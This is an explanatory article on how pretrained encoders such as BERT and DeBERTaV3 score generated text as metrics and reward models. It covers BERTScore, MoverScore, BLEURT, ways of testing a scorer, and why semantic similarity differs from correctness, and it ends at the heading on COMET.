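# Pretrained transformer encoders as reward and scoring models for generated text

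## What is a pretrained encoder, and how does it turn a text into a score?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that takes a whole text as input and outputs vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in context. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Encoders are poor at writing text, but with one small added layer, an encoder outputs a single number. Researchers use that number to score text written by other models, called generators. The score can estimate the quality of a translation, the correctness of an answer, or the faithfulness of a summary to its source, or predict which of two replies people would prefer.

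These scores have three uses. In evaluation, a researcher averages them over a test set to compare two generators, and the scoring function is called a metric. In selection, a generator writes several candidates for the same input and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In training, an algorithm uses the score as a reward and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that supplies scores for selection or training is called a reward model. A scorer may be accurate enough to compare two generators but not to train one, because training pushes the generator towards any output that scores highly, including outputs the scorer overrates by mistake.

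### Why word overlap was not enough

For years the standard metrics counted shared words. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, compares a candidate with a human reference translation. It computes the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, usually for each *n* from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of those shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, puts more weight on recall. Its basic form computes the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. Both metrics take little compute and need no training.

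They also give little credit for a correct paraphrase. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares two words with the reference and the correct one shares only "cars". BLEU also barely drops when a translation swaps cause and effect by turning "A because B" into "B because A", if both clauses are long, since nearly all the short n-grams survive. These metrics also need a reference to compare against, and most questions that people ask a chatbot don't have one.

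To avoid these faults, a scorer has to compare meanings, so it needs a representation in which "foreign" and "imported" are close together when the text is about cars.

### From words to vectors

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). It then looks up a vector for each token in a table. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks which of two input texts the token belongs to. In the smaller BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger.

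The central operation in each layer is self-attention. For a token *i*, the layer computes a weight *a*ᵢⱼ for every token *j*; the weights are positive and sum to 1. It then updates the vector of token *i* using the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *v*ⱼ is a transformed copy of token *j*'s vector. The resulting vectors are called contextual because they depend on the surrounding text. After several layers, the vector for "charge" in "the battery holds its charge" differs from the vector for "charge" in "the minister denied the charge".

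In an encoder, *j* ranges over the entire text, so attention is bidirectional. In a left-to-right generator, or decoder, *a*ᵢⱼ is zero whenever *j* comes after *i*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) observes that people have mainly used "large language models" to mean decoders since ChatGPT. This restriction on attention makes sense for writing, because the later words do not exist yet. A text being scored is already complete, so the restriction discards information. For example, the vectors of an opening sentence cannot reflect that the last sentence contradicts it. A decoder used as a scorer usually computes its score from the final token, the only position that can attend to the whole text.

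Encoders learn from unlabelled text by filling gaps. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The loss is the sum of −log *p*(original token | corrupted text) over the selected positions. They did not mask every selected token because the mask symbol never appears once the model is in use, and a network that had only made predictions at mask symbols would be badly prepared for ordinary text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

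Devlin and colleagues compared the smaller BERT model with OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder of the same size and nearly the same architecture apart from the attention. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 79.6 and GPT 75.1. BERT had also trained on more text, so its two-sided view may not account for the whole difference.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe, varying only the attention pattern and the training objective. On MNLI, a dataset for entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), an encoder with 150 million parameters reached 89.2% accuracy and a decoder with 400 million reached 88.2%. Decoders did clearly better on tasks that require generation. Converting a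 finished decoder into an encoder with a further 50 billion tokens of masked training did not close the gap on MNLI. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found the opposite, that starting left-to-right and switching to masking later works better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's pretraining budget of only 100 billion tokens, compared with their own 2 trillion. These results don't settle how encoders and decoders compare far above a billion parameters, where hardly any encoders exist and where the generative models that people prompt as graders (LLM judges) are found.

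### From vectors to a number

The method for turning an encoder into a scorer has hardly changed since 2018. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the same two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning, with a small added "head". The steps below show how this works for a translation and its source.

1. Join the texts into one sequence: a classification token, CLS, then the source, then a separator token, SEP, then the translation, then a closing separator. A reference translation, if there is one, can follow in the same way.
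2. Run the encoder. It outputs one vector per token.
3. Pool the vectors into a single vector *h*. The common choices are to keep only the vector at the CLS position, to average all the vectors, or to take the largest value in each coordinate. RoBERTa has no CLS token, and its start-of-sentence token does the same job, as *DefSent* (2021) notes.
4. Apply a linear layer, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h* and *b* is a constant.
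5. Read off *s*. For a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid function squeezes *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. For entailment, the layer has three outputs and a softmax function turns them into three probabilities that sum to 1.

With 768-number vectors, the new layer for a single score has 769 parameters, compared with 110 million in the encoder. Fine-tuning on labelled examples adjusts all of these parameters together. If the labels are ratings, the usual loss is the squared difference between *s* and the rating. If they are categories, it is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. If they are human preferences between two texts, the loss depends on the difference between the texts' scores. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors.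 They found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run.

Fine-tuning matters because BERT's pooled vectors are a poor measure of sentence similarity without it. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested whether the similarity of two sentences' vectors, taken from BERT without fine-tuning, matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were. Over seven datasets, the CLS vector reached an average rank correlation of 29 (100 is perfect agreement), and the average of all the vectors reached 55. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context, gave 61. BERT's output contains information about similarity, but a plain comparison of pooled vectors does not recover it. BERTScore, a metric from Zhang and colleagues, does better by matching individual tokens, and it does so without using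 human ratings.

### Joint or separate encoding

The recipe above uses a cross-encoder, which takes both texts as one input, so every token of the translation can attend to every token of the source. A bi-encoder instead encodes each text separately and then compares the two pooled vectors, for instance by cosine similarity.

A cross-encoder can take far longer than a bi-encoder to compare many texts. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder has to process about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Reimers and Gurevych estimated that this would take 65 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Their bi-encoder computed the 10,000 vectors in about 5 seconds and compared them all in about a hundredth of a second.

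How much accuracy the bi-encoder loses depends on the data. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the two designs scored about the same when fine-tuned only on that benchmark, with rank correlations of 84.3 for the cross-encoder and 84.7 for the bi-encoder. When both were first trained on about a million entailment pairs, the cross-encoder scored higher, 88.3 to 85.4. The gap was widest on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. The designs were within a point of each other when the training data covered all three topics, but on a topic absent from training, the cross-encoder scored 57.2 and the bi-encoder 50.7. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this to joint attention, which lets the cross-encoder compare two arguments word by word, whereas the bi-encoder must place an unfamiliar argument correctly in the vector space before comparing it with the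 other.

Cross-encoders suit most scoring of generated text. Each output only has to be checked against its own source or question, so the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of outputs. It grows quadratically when every candidate has to be compared with every other.

### The main encoder families

A handful of pretrained encoders underlie most of the scorers in use. The table gives the commonly used sizes.

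| Encoder | Year | Parameters (millions) | Input length (tokens) | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110; 340 | 512 | English |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 125; 355 | 512 | English |
| XLM-R | 2019 | 270; 550 | 512 | 100 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 2021 | 183; 434 | 512 | English |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 149; 395 | 8,192 | mainly English |
| EuroBERT | 2025 | 210; 610; 2,100 | 8,192 | 15 |

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, on ten times as much text. It also dropped BERT's second pretraining task, predicting whether two passages were adjacent in the original document, without hurting performance. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) extended masked training to 100 languages with XLM-R.

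DeBERTaV3 departs further from BERT, starting with its use of separate vectors for a token's content and position. He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, also replaced gap-filling with replaced-token detection, in which a small auxiliary network fills the gaps with plausible words and the main network labels every token as original or replaced. This change alone raised accuracy on MNLI from 86.3% to 88.8%.

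*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which returned to training on masked words and was designed for speed and long inputs. In two out of three layers, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Input length matters for scoring because the source, the output and any reference must all fit within the limit, and 512 tokens is somewhat under 400 English words. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) found in *EuroBERT* that XLM-R became notably worse at scoring summaries when inputs were long, while EuroBERT's performance held up.

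The newer ModernBERT does not always outperform DeBERTaV3. Warner and colleagues reported that the smaller ModernBERT scored slightly higher than the smaller DeBERTaV3 on GLUE, 88.4 to 88.1, but the larger ModernBERT scored lower than the larger DeBERTaV3, 90.4 to 91.4. However, the two families were trained on different text, and ModernBERT's training data is not public. To remove that difference, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained a French ModernBERT on the same public set of 275 billion tokens as an existing French DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on every task. It led by 84.8% to 83.3% on entailment, by 83.0 to 81.3 on question answering, and by smaller margins on reviews and paraphrases, though the paraphrase gap was within the variation between runs. DeBERTaV3 had made only one pass over the data, compared with about three for ModernBERT.

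ModernBERT's advantage was efficiency. It needed 1,300 GPU-hours to train on a trillion tokens, while DeBERTaV3 needed about 2,700 for roughly a quarter as many, though Antoun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to software optimisations that DeBERTa's code lacks. Some ModernBERT runs also failed to converge during fine-tuning on question answering. The study covers one language and one model size, and it cannot separate the effect of DeBERTaV3's architecture from that of its pretraining task, although the jump on MNLI that He and colleagues measured suggests that the task explains a good part of the model's performance. DeBERTaV3 still looks like the safer starting point for a scorer with short inputs. ModernBERT is better suited to long documents or very large volumes because it processes texts of varying length about four times as fast.

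A test on actual scoring tasks supports the same conclusion. Boizard and colleagues fine-tuned several multilingual encoders to predict human ratings of translations. When the models were given no reference translation, the multilingual DeBERTaV3, with 280 million parameters, reached a rank correlation of 42.0. It beat every EuroBERT, including the one with 2.1 billion parameters (38.7). Only an XLM-R with 3.5 billion parameters did better, at 44.5.

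### How to test a scorer

Those last figures are correlations with human ratings, the most common test of a scorer. Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line. Spearman correlation measures the same thing for their ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of outputs that the scorer and humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. All three run from −1 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100.

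Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model and humans put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, so a τ of 0.3 means agreement on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It is the natural test when the human data consists of choices between two replies rather than ratings.

A metric's correlation with human ratings means different things for whole systems and for single outputs. At the system level, a researcher averages each generator's scores over a test set and compares the averages with average human ratings. At the segment level, the researcher compares scores and ratings output by output. Zhang and colleagues report that in the 2018 round of WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, BLEU's system-level Pearson correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 for six of the seven languages translated into English. (The exception, Turkish,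 had 0.66, but only five systems took part, too few to conclude much.) BLEU can do this well and still get the sentence about cars wrong because averaging reduces error. If the errors on single sentences are independent, the error of a mean over 2,000 sentences is about 45 times smaller. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, such as one towards a particular system's style.

Averaging does not help with selection or training, because both depend on distinguishing between several outputs for the same input. A high segment-level correlation can also be misleading. If some source sentences are much harder to translate than others, a scorer can get a high correlation by recognising the hard sentences, yet be unable to rank five translations of the same sentence. Pairwise accuracy among outputs for the same input is the appropriate test.

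Calibration is a separate property of scores meant to be read as probabilities. A correctness scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The usual summary measure groups predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Ranking tests cannot detect poor calibration, because halving every probability would leave the order unchanged. Calibration matters when software applies a threshold, such as withholding every answer that scores below 0.9.

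## How can an encoder compare two texts without being trained on ratings?

Pretraining on masked words gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. An encoder can therefore compare a generated text with a reference without any human ratings. It needs only a rule for turning the two sets of vectors into one number. BERTScore pairs individual tokens, MoverScore spreads each token's weight over several tokens in the other text, and embedding cosine compares one vector per text.

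### How BERTScore works

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in April 2019, runs the encoder on each text separately, like a bi-encoder, but keeps every token's vector instead of pooling them.

1. Encode the reference, which has *k* tokens, and the candidate, which has *m*. Take the token vectors from one chosen layer.
2. Scale every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.
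3. Fill a table with *k* rows and *m* columns, where *S*ᵢⱼ is the cosine between reference token *i* and candidate token *j*.
4. Compute recall, *R* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ, by averaging the largest value in each row.
5. Compute precision, *P* = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ, by averaging the largest value in each column.
6. Combine them as *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), known as F1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the reference "the weather is cold today" and the candidate "it is freezing today". BLEU gives a higher score to "the weather is sunny today" than to this candidate. The cosines below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

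| | it | is | freezing | today | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| weather | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cold | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| today | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Column maximum | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |

The five row maxima add up to 4.00, so recall is 0.80. The four column maxima add up to 3.40, so precision is 0.85, and F1 is about 0.82. The matching is greedy, so each token matches the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other matches. Here "weather" and "cold" both match "freezing". Recall falls when the candidate leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something the reference lacks.

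An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. A token's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), −log of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it. A token in every reference has weight 0, and one in 1% of them has weight 4.6. Recall becomes a weighted average, Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ) maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ idf(*x*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th reference token, and precision is weighted in the same way. If "the" and "is" had weight 1 in the example and the other three words weight 4, recall would drop slightly, to 0.79, because "weather", which has no good match, would count for more.

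The last layer of an encoder is a poor source of vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested every layer of a dozen encoders against human ratings from the 2016 WMT competition, and the correlation dropped sharply in the final layers. A plausible reason is that these layers specialise in predicting masked words. The best layer was the 9th of 12 in the smaller BERT and the 17th of 24 in the larger RoBERTa. BERTScore uses human ratings only to choose this layer.

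The larger RoBERTa became the usual choice for English, though people now use many others. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) takes vectors from layer 40 of a DeBERTa fine-tuned on entailment, and a newer software package, documented in *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, defaults to the smaller ModernBERT. Scores from different encoders or layers are not comparable, so the original package prints the encoder, layer and weighting next to every score.

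### Why raw scores look high

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores mostly fall near the top of that range. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" scores 0.86 against "look at the dogs". Zhang and colleagues suspect this happens because encoders learn token vectors that all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine.

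Their remedy is baseline rescaling. For each encoder and language, they paired a million sentences at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged the BERTScore of these unrelated pairs to get a baseline *b*. The rescaled score is (*F* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which is 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for a perfect match. With *b* = 0.85, a raw score of 0.93 becomes 0.08/0.15, or about 0.53. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, and because it is linear, it doesn't change rankings or correlations with human ratings.

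In the documentation of the original package, *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same example texts score 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled with the larger RoBERTa. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, which can be used to rescale the raw scores that papers report. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four generators answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared the answers with summaries of the human replies. BERTScores with the larger RoBERTa averaged between 83.3% and 84.8%, which they describe as high semantic alignment. If they used the package's default layer, those averages rescale to between roughly 0.01 and 0.10, barely above the scores of random sentence pairs.

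### MoverScore: matching by optimal transport

Greedy matching lets any number of tokens share one partner. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, removed that freedom by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens according to their idf. The algorithm moves the weight of one text onto the other as cheaply as possible:

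minimise Σᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ,

where *F*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from token *i* to token *j* and *C*ᵢⱼ is the distance between their vectors. All the weight of each token *i* has to leave, and each token *j* has to receive exactly its own weight.

In the weather example, suppose that all tokens within a text have equal weight and that distance is 1 minus the cosine (MoverScore itself uses Euclidean distance). Each of the five reference tokens then has a weight of 0.20, and each of the four candidate tokens can receive 0.25. All the weight from "cold" moves to "freezing", which can then receive only 0.05 from "weather". The other 0.15 from "weather" moves to "it", "is" and "today", which are worse matches. The average cosine, weighted by the amount moved, is 0.78, compared with a greedy recall of 0.80. The transport score is lower because one candidate word can no longer count as a full match for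 two reference words.

At the same time, Zhao and colleagues switched to a BERT fine-tuned on entailment. Instead of choosing one layer, they combined the last five by taking the average, minimum and maximum of each coordinate across them.

### Embedding cosine: one vector per text

The simplest comparison is the bi-encoder's cosine between two pooled vectors, but it works poorly with an encoder that has only been pretrained. Reimers and Gurevych improved it by fine-tuning the encoder on about a million sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither, with no similarity ratings. They encoded the two sentences of each pair separately, averaged the token vectors to get *u* and *v*, and trained a small classifier to predict the label from *u*, *v* and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |*u* − *v*|. They then discarded the classifier and compared *u* and *v* by cosine. Less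 than 20 minutes of fine-tuning raised the average rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.55 to 0.75.

Without this fine-tuning, the similarity scores are almost meaningless. Krishnappa and colleagues also computed cosines between averaged vectors from a RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned this way, and all four generators scored above 99%. They concluded that the generators reword the human replies but preserve their meaning. However, an entailment model (BART, an encoder-decoder) labelled 86–90% of the same pairs neutral, meaning that the answer neither followed from the summary nor contradicted it. The answers may have made different points about the same question.

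Embedding cosine is less strict about wording and length than BERTScore. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, includes both BERTScore and SemScore, which uses embedding cosine. Longer outputs tended to have lower BERTScores (a correlation of −0.37), because tokens without a counterpart in the reference reduce precision. Mistral Large 3 ranked first among generators on SemScore and on factual correctness, which an LLM judge measured by comparing claims, but 16th on BERTScore. Across generators, SemScore and factual correctness had a correlation of 0.83, so SemScore is a reasonable way to rank generators on this benchmark, though not necessarily single outputs.

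### How well the scores matched human ratings in 2019

Zhang and colleagues' main test used the 2018 WMT competition, with 149 translation systems and 14 language pairs. BLEU already correlated so well with human ratings of whole systems that BERTScore had little room to improve. On single sentences, averaged over the seven languages translated into English, Kendall's τ was 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.23 for BLEU. This means BERTScore put about 68% of pairs of translations in the same order as the human raters, and BLEU about 62%. BERTScore also did better than RUSE (0.32), a metric trained on human ratings from earlier competitions, even though none of BERTScore's own weights were trained on ratings.

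Rarity weighting made little difference for translation but helped with image captions. Zhang and colleagues tested metrics on 12 captioning systems, using how often people judged each system's captions at least as good as human ones. BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.89 with that measure, or 0.92 with rarity weighting, while precision had a correlation of −0.11 and F1 had 0.32. Twelve systems is a small sample, but the gap suggests that the choice between precision, recall and F1 can matter more than the choice of metric. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation.

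They also used 667 pairs of questions to test sensitivity to word order, BLEU's weakness in the "A because B" example. Many of the non-paraphrases differed only by swapped words, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The probability that a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one was 0.69 for BERTScore and 0.53 for BLEU, where chance is 0.5. Contextual vectors carry some information about word order, but not enough to identify the paraphrases reliably.

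Zhao and colleagues reported that MoverScore's average Pearson correlation with ratings of single sentences was 0.743 on the 2017 competition's translations into English, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore. The gain came from the entailment fine-tuning and the mixing of layers, and the matching rule hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding MoverScore's improvements to BERTScore one at a time. With a plain BERT for both, BERTScore's greedy matching averaged 0.717 over the seven languages and MoverScore's optimal transport averaged 0.698. With all the improvements, the averages were 0.739 and 0.737. Zhao and colleagues also found only a marginal benefit from transport. They suggest that greedy matching is less crude than it looks because each contextual vector already contains information about the whole sentence.

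Pooling lowered the correlation more, from 0.743 to 0.667, when Zhao and colleagues used the same fine-tuned BERT but compared one vector per sentence. None of the metrics did well on short replies from dialogue systems about hotels and restaurants, where rank correlations with human ratings stayed below 0.3. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the encoders represent names and numbers poorly.

### Why relatedness is not correctness

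"Cold" and "sunny" both fit the gap in "the weather is ___ today", so masked training tends to give them similar vectors, even though swapping one for the other makes the sentence false. Suppose the reference is "the weather is cold today", the cosine between "cold" and "sunny" is 0.70, and each of the other four words has a cosine of 0.95 with its copy in "the weather is sunny today". The wrong sentence then scores 0.90, while the correct paraphrase "it is freezing today" scores 0.82. Real cosines will differ, but the problem is general because a wrong answer on the right subject shares most of its words and context with the right answer, and BERTScore averages over all of them.

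Zhang and colleagues found such cases among 560 German-to-English translations. One translation had "English" where the reference mentioned a lack of knowledge of the German language. Human raters ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. The raters ranked it 124th, while BERTScore ranked it 551st.

Longer answers can share even more context with a reference. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) gave four generators open-ended questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. It scored the answers with BERTScore against the official solutions and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, which had the solution and a marking scheme. The table gives average scores in per cent.

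| Generator | University exams: BERTScore | University exams: judge | School exams: BERTScore | School exams: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.86 | 75.49 | 71.29 | 84.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.88 | 74.01 | 69.36 | 83.46 |
| KriKri-8B | 64.77 | 59.33 | 68.31 | 69.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.68 | 30.81 | 67.11 | 45.48 |

On the university exams, BERTScore ranked Llama second and Qwen last, while the judge ranked Qwen first and Llama last. On the school exams the two rankings agree, but the judge's scores span 39 points and BERTScore's span 4. Kyriazi and colleagues say that BERTScore over-reports Llama's performance, since it gives 65.68% where the judge gives 30.81%. But these percentages are on different scales, and a BERTScore of 65.68% doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers were right, so the different rankings on the university exams are better evidence against the metric.

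One school problem shows how this happens. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them, Orpheus gives some to Hypatia, and the question is how many each had at the start. The correct answer is 21 and 6, but Llama answered 15 and 12, which is how many they have afterwards. The judge gave this answer 0, and BERTScore gave it 0.70. The wrong answer has the same names and subject as the official solution, and the same numbers, because the official solution calculates 15 and 12 as an intermediate step.

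Kyriazi and colleagues don't say which encoder they used or whether they rescaled the scores, so 0.70 may be close to what unrelated Greek texts would score. The judge also makes mistakes. It gave a quarter of the marks to one wrong answer about Ancient Greek, but such leniency would have raised Llama's marks, not lowered them.

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a larger English test. It sorted 7,827 short answers into eight classes, from exact to contradictory, using language model labels that people had checked on a sample. BERTScore gave the more correct of two answers the higher score 56% of the time, compared with 55% for ROUGE and 50% by chance. The dataset contains many deliberate near-misses, on which a similarity score is expected to be unreliable. In *MedMeta* (2026), the medical conclusions from five of six generators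 scored no lower on BERTScore when the generators were given negated evidence instead of the true evidence. The weakness also affects training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* found that optimising for BERTScore alone slightly reduced how much of the source text's information the outputs preserved.

*A-VERT* (2025) reduces the problem without collecting ratings by measuring a generated answer's similarity to known wrong answers as well as to correct ones. Both kinds of answer share the question's subject, which raises both similarities, so the difference between them depends more on what separates right from wrong. The method needs plausible wrong answers, which most tasks other than multiple-choice questions don't provide.

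## How is an encoder trained to predict human ratings of quality?

BERTScore drops sharply when a translator converts feet into metres, but much less when "English" replaces "German", because its method doesn't account for which differences matter to readers. Human ratings do reflect this, so fine-tuning an encoder on enough rated examples can bring its score close to the rating a person would give. Most of this work concerns machine translation, because the WMT competitions produce a new set of rated translations every year.

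### Direct assessment and error annotation

In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) report in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that WMT's DA scores from 2015 to 2023 come mostly from non-experts and cover nearly 50 language pairs.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work, because a professional translator marks each error and labels its category and severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores 7, and lower is better. WMT's MQM data starts in 2020 and covers only seven language pairs up to 2024. That year WMT added a compromise called error span annotation (ESA), in which an expert marks errors and their severity and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

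All of these ratings are noisy, and some are very noisy. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) attributes the noise in DA to a shortage of annotators. When there were few ratings per translation, WMT's organisers used the scores only to decide which of two translations was better, and threw out pairs whose scores differed by 25 points or less. In 2017 they had 15 ratings per translation, and *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) describes that year's ratings as almost perfectly repeatable. The 2018 and 2019 ratings were noisier.

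Expert raters can disagree too. For the 2025 competition, two people rated each translation in most language pairs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how well the second person's scores identified the translations that the first had scored below 10. F1 was 98% for English to Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had written the wrong variety of Arabic, but 46% for Icelandic, 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. A model that saw only the English source also got 13% on Russian.

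Noise does less harm in training than in testing. Suppose that a scorer outputs *ŷ* for a text *x* and that the rating *y* varies from rater to rater. The expected squared error is

E[(*y* − *ŷ*)²] = Var(*y* | *x*) + (E[*y* | *x*] − *ŷ*)².

The scorer can't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when *ŷ* equals the average rating that people would give. Random disagreement therefore means that training needs more examples, but it doesn't bias the scorer, whereas consistent differences between raters do. If the strict raters all work on one language, the scorer will score that language too low. The usual remedy is z-normalisation, which subtracts each rater's mean score and divides by that rater's standard deviation.

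Noise in human ratings limits the correlation a scorer can reach in testing. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, a scorer that predicted the average rating perfectly would correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with one rater's scores.

### BLEURT: synthetic errors before human ratings

BLEURT is an English metric that Sellam and colleagues built at Google. It is a cross-encoder for the reference and the candidate, with a linear layer on the CLS vector. Its training has three stages:

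1. ordinary BERT pretraining on masked words;
2. training on millions of synthetic sentence pairs, with targets that software computes;
3. fine-tuning on human ratings with squared-error loss, (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)².

The second stage was new. A few thousand ratings can't cover every kind of error, and generators improve, so a metric trained on output from 2015 may be less accurate on output from 2019.

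Sellam and colleagues made the pairs by altering 1.8 million Wikipedia passages to get about 6.5 million variants. They masked up to 15 tokens in a sentence and used BERT to fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence with some words changed. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which gives paraphrases and some realistic translation mistakes. In about 30% of cases they then deleted random words, so that the training data included truncated and nearly empty outputs.

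Each pair had nine automatically computed targets in place of human ratings. Three were BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Four estimated how likely each sentence was to be a round-trip translation of the other, through French or through German. One was the set of entailment, contradiction and neutral probabilities from a BERT fine-tuned on entailment, and the last indicated whether the variant came from round-trip translation or from mask-filling. Each target had its own linear layer on the CLS vector, and training minimised a weighted sum of the nine losses.

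Sellam and colleagues also trained versions that skipped the second stage. The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over translations into English from seven languages.

| WMT test year | Rated examples for training | Larger BLEURT | Larger, no synthetic stage | Smaller BLEURT | Smaller, no synthetic stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
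| 2018 | 9,492 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 |

The stage helped most in 2017, when there were few ratings to train on. The lower figures for 2018 and 2019 partly reflect noisier ratings. Without the stage, the smaller model scored 56.8 in 2017, below the 58.0 of BERTScore with the larger RoBERTa, even though BERTScore isn't trained on ratings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because RoBERTa is a stronger encoder than the smaller BERT, but it suggests that training on a few thousand ratings alone doesn't help much.

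The synthetic stage helped much more when the test translations were better than the training translations. Sellam and colleagues sampled the 2017 data so that low-rated translations went mostly into training and high-rated ones mostly into the test set, and increased this skew in steps. BLEURT without the synthetic stage soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU. The full BLEURT stayed ahead of both until the most extreme setting, which left only 12% of the training examples, nearly all of them bad translations. A similar mismatch between training and test translations arises with any metric in use, because it was trained on ratings of older systems.

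Of the nine targets, training on BERTScore, entailment or the round-trip probabilities improved the final metric, while training on BLEU or ROUGE made it slightly worse. Sellam and colleagues kept those two because they might help on tasks where word overlap does correlate with quality.

BLEURT also worked on a task other than translation, describing facts from a database in English. When trained on synthetic data but no translation ratings, it was competitive with existing metrics after further training on 836 of the task's 4,677 rated outputs. When also trained on translation ratings, it roughly matched BERTScore without training on any of those outputs.

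### COMET: adding the source

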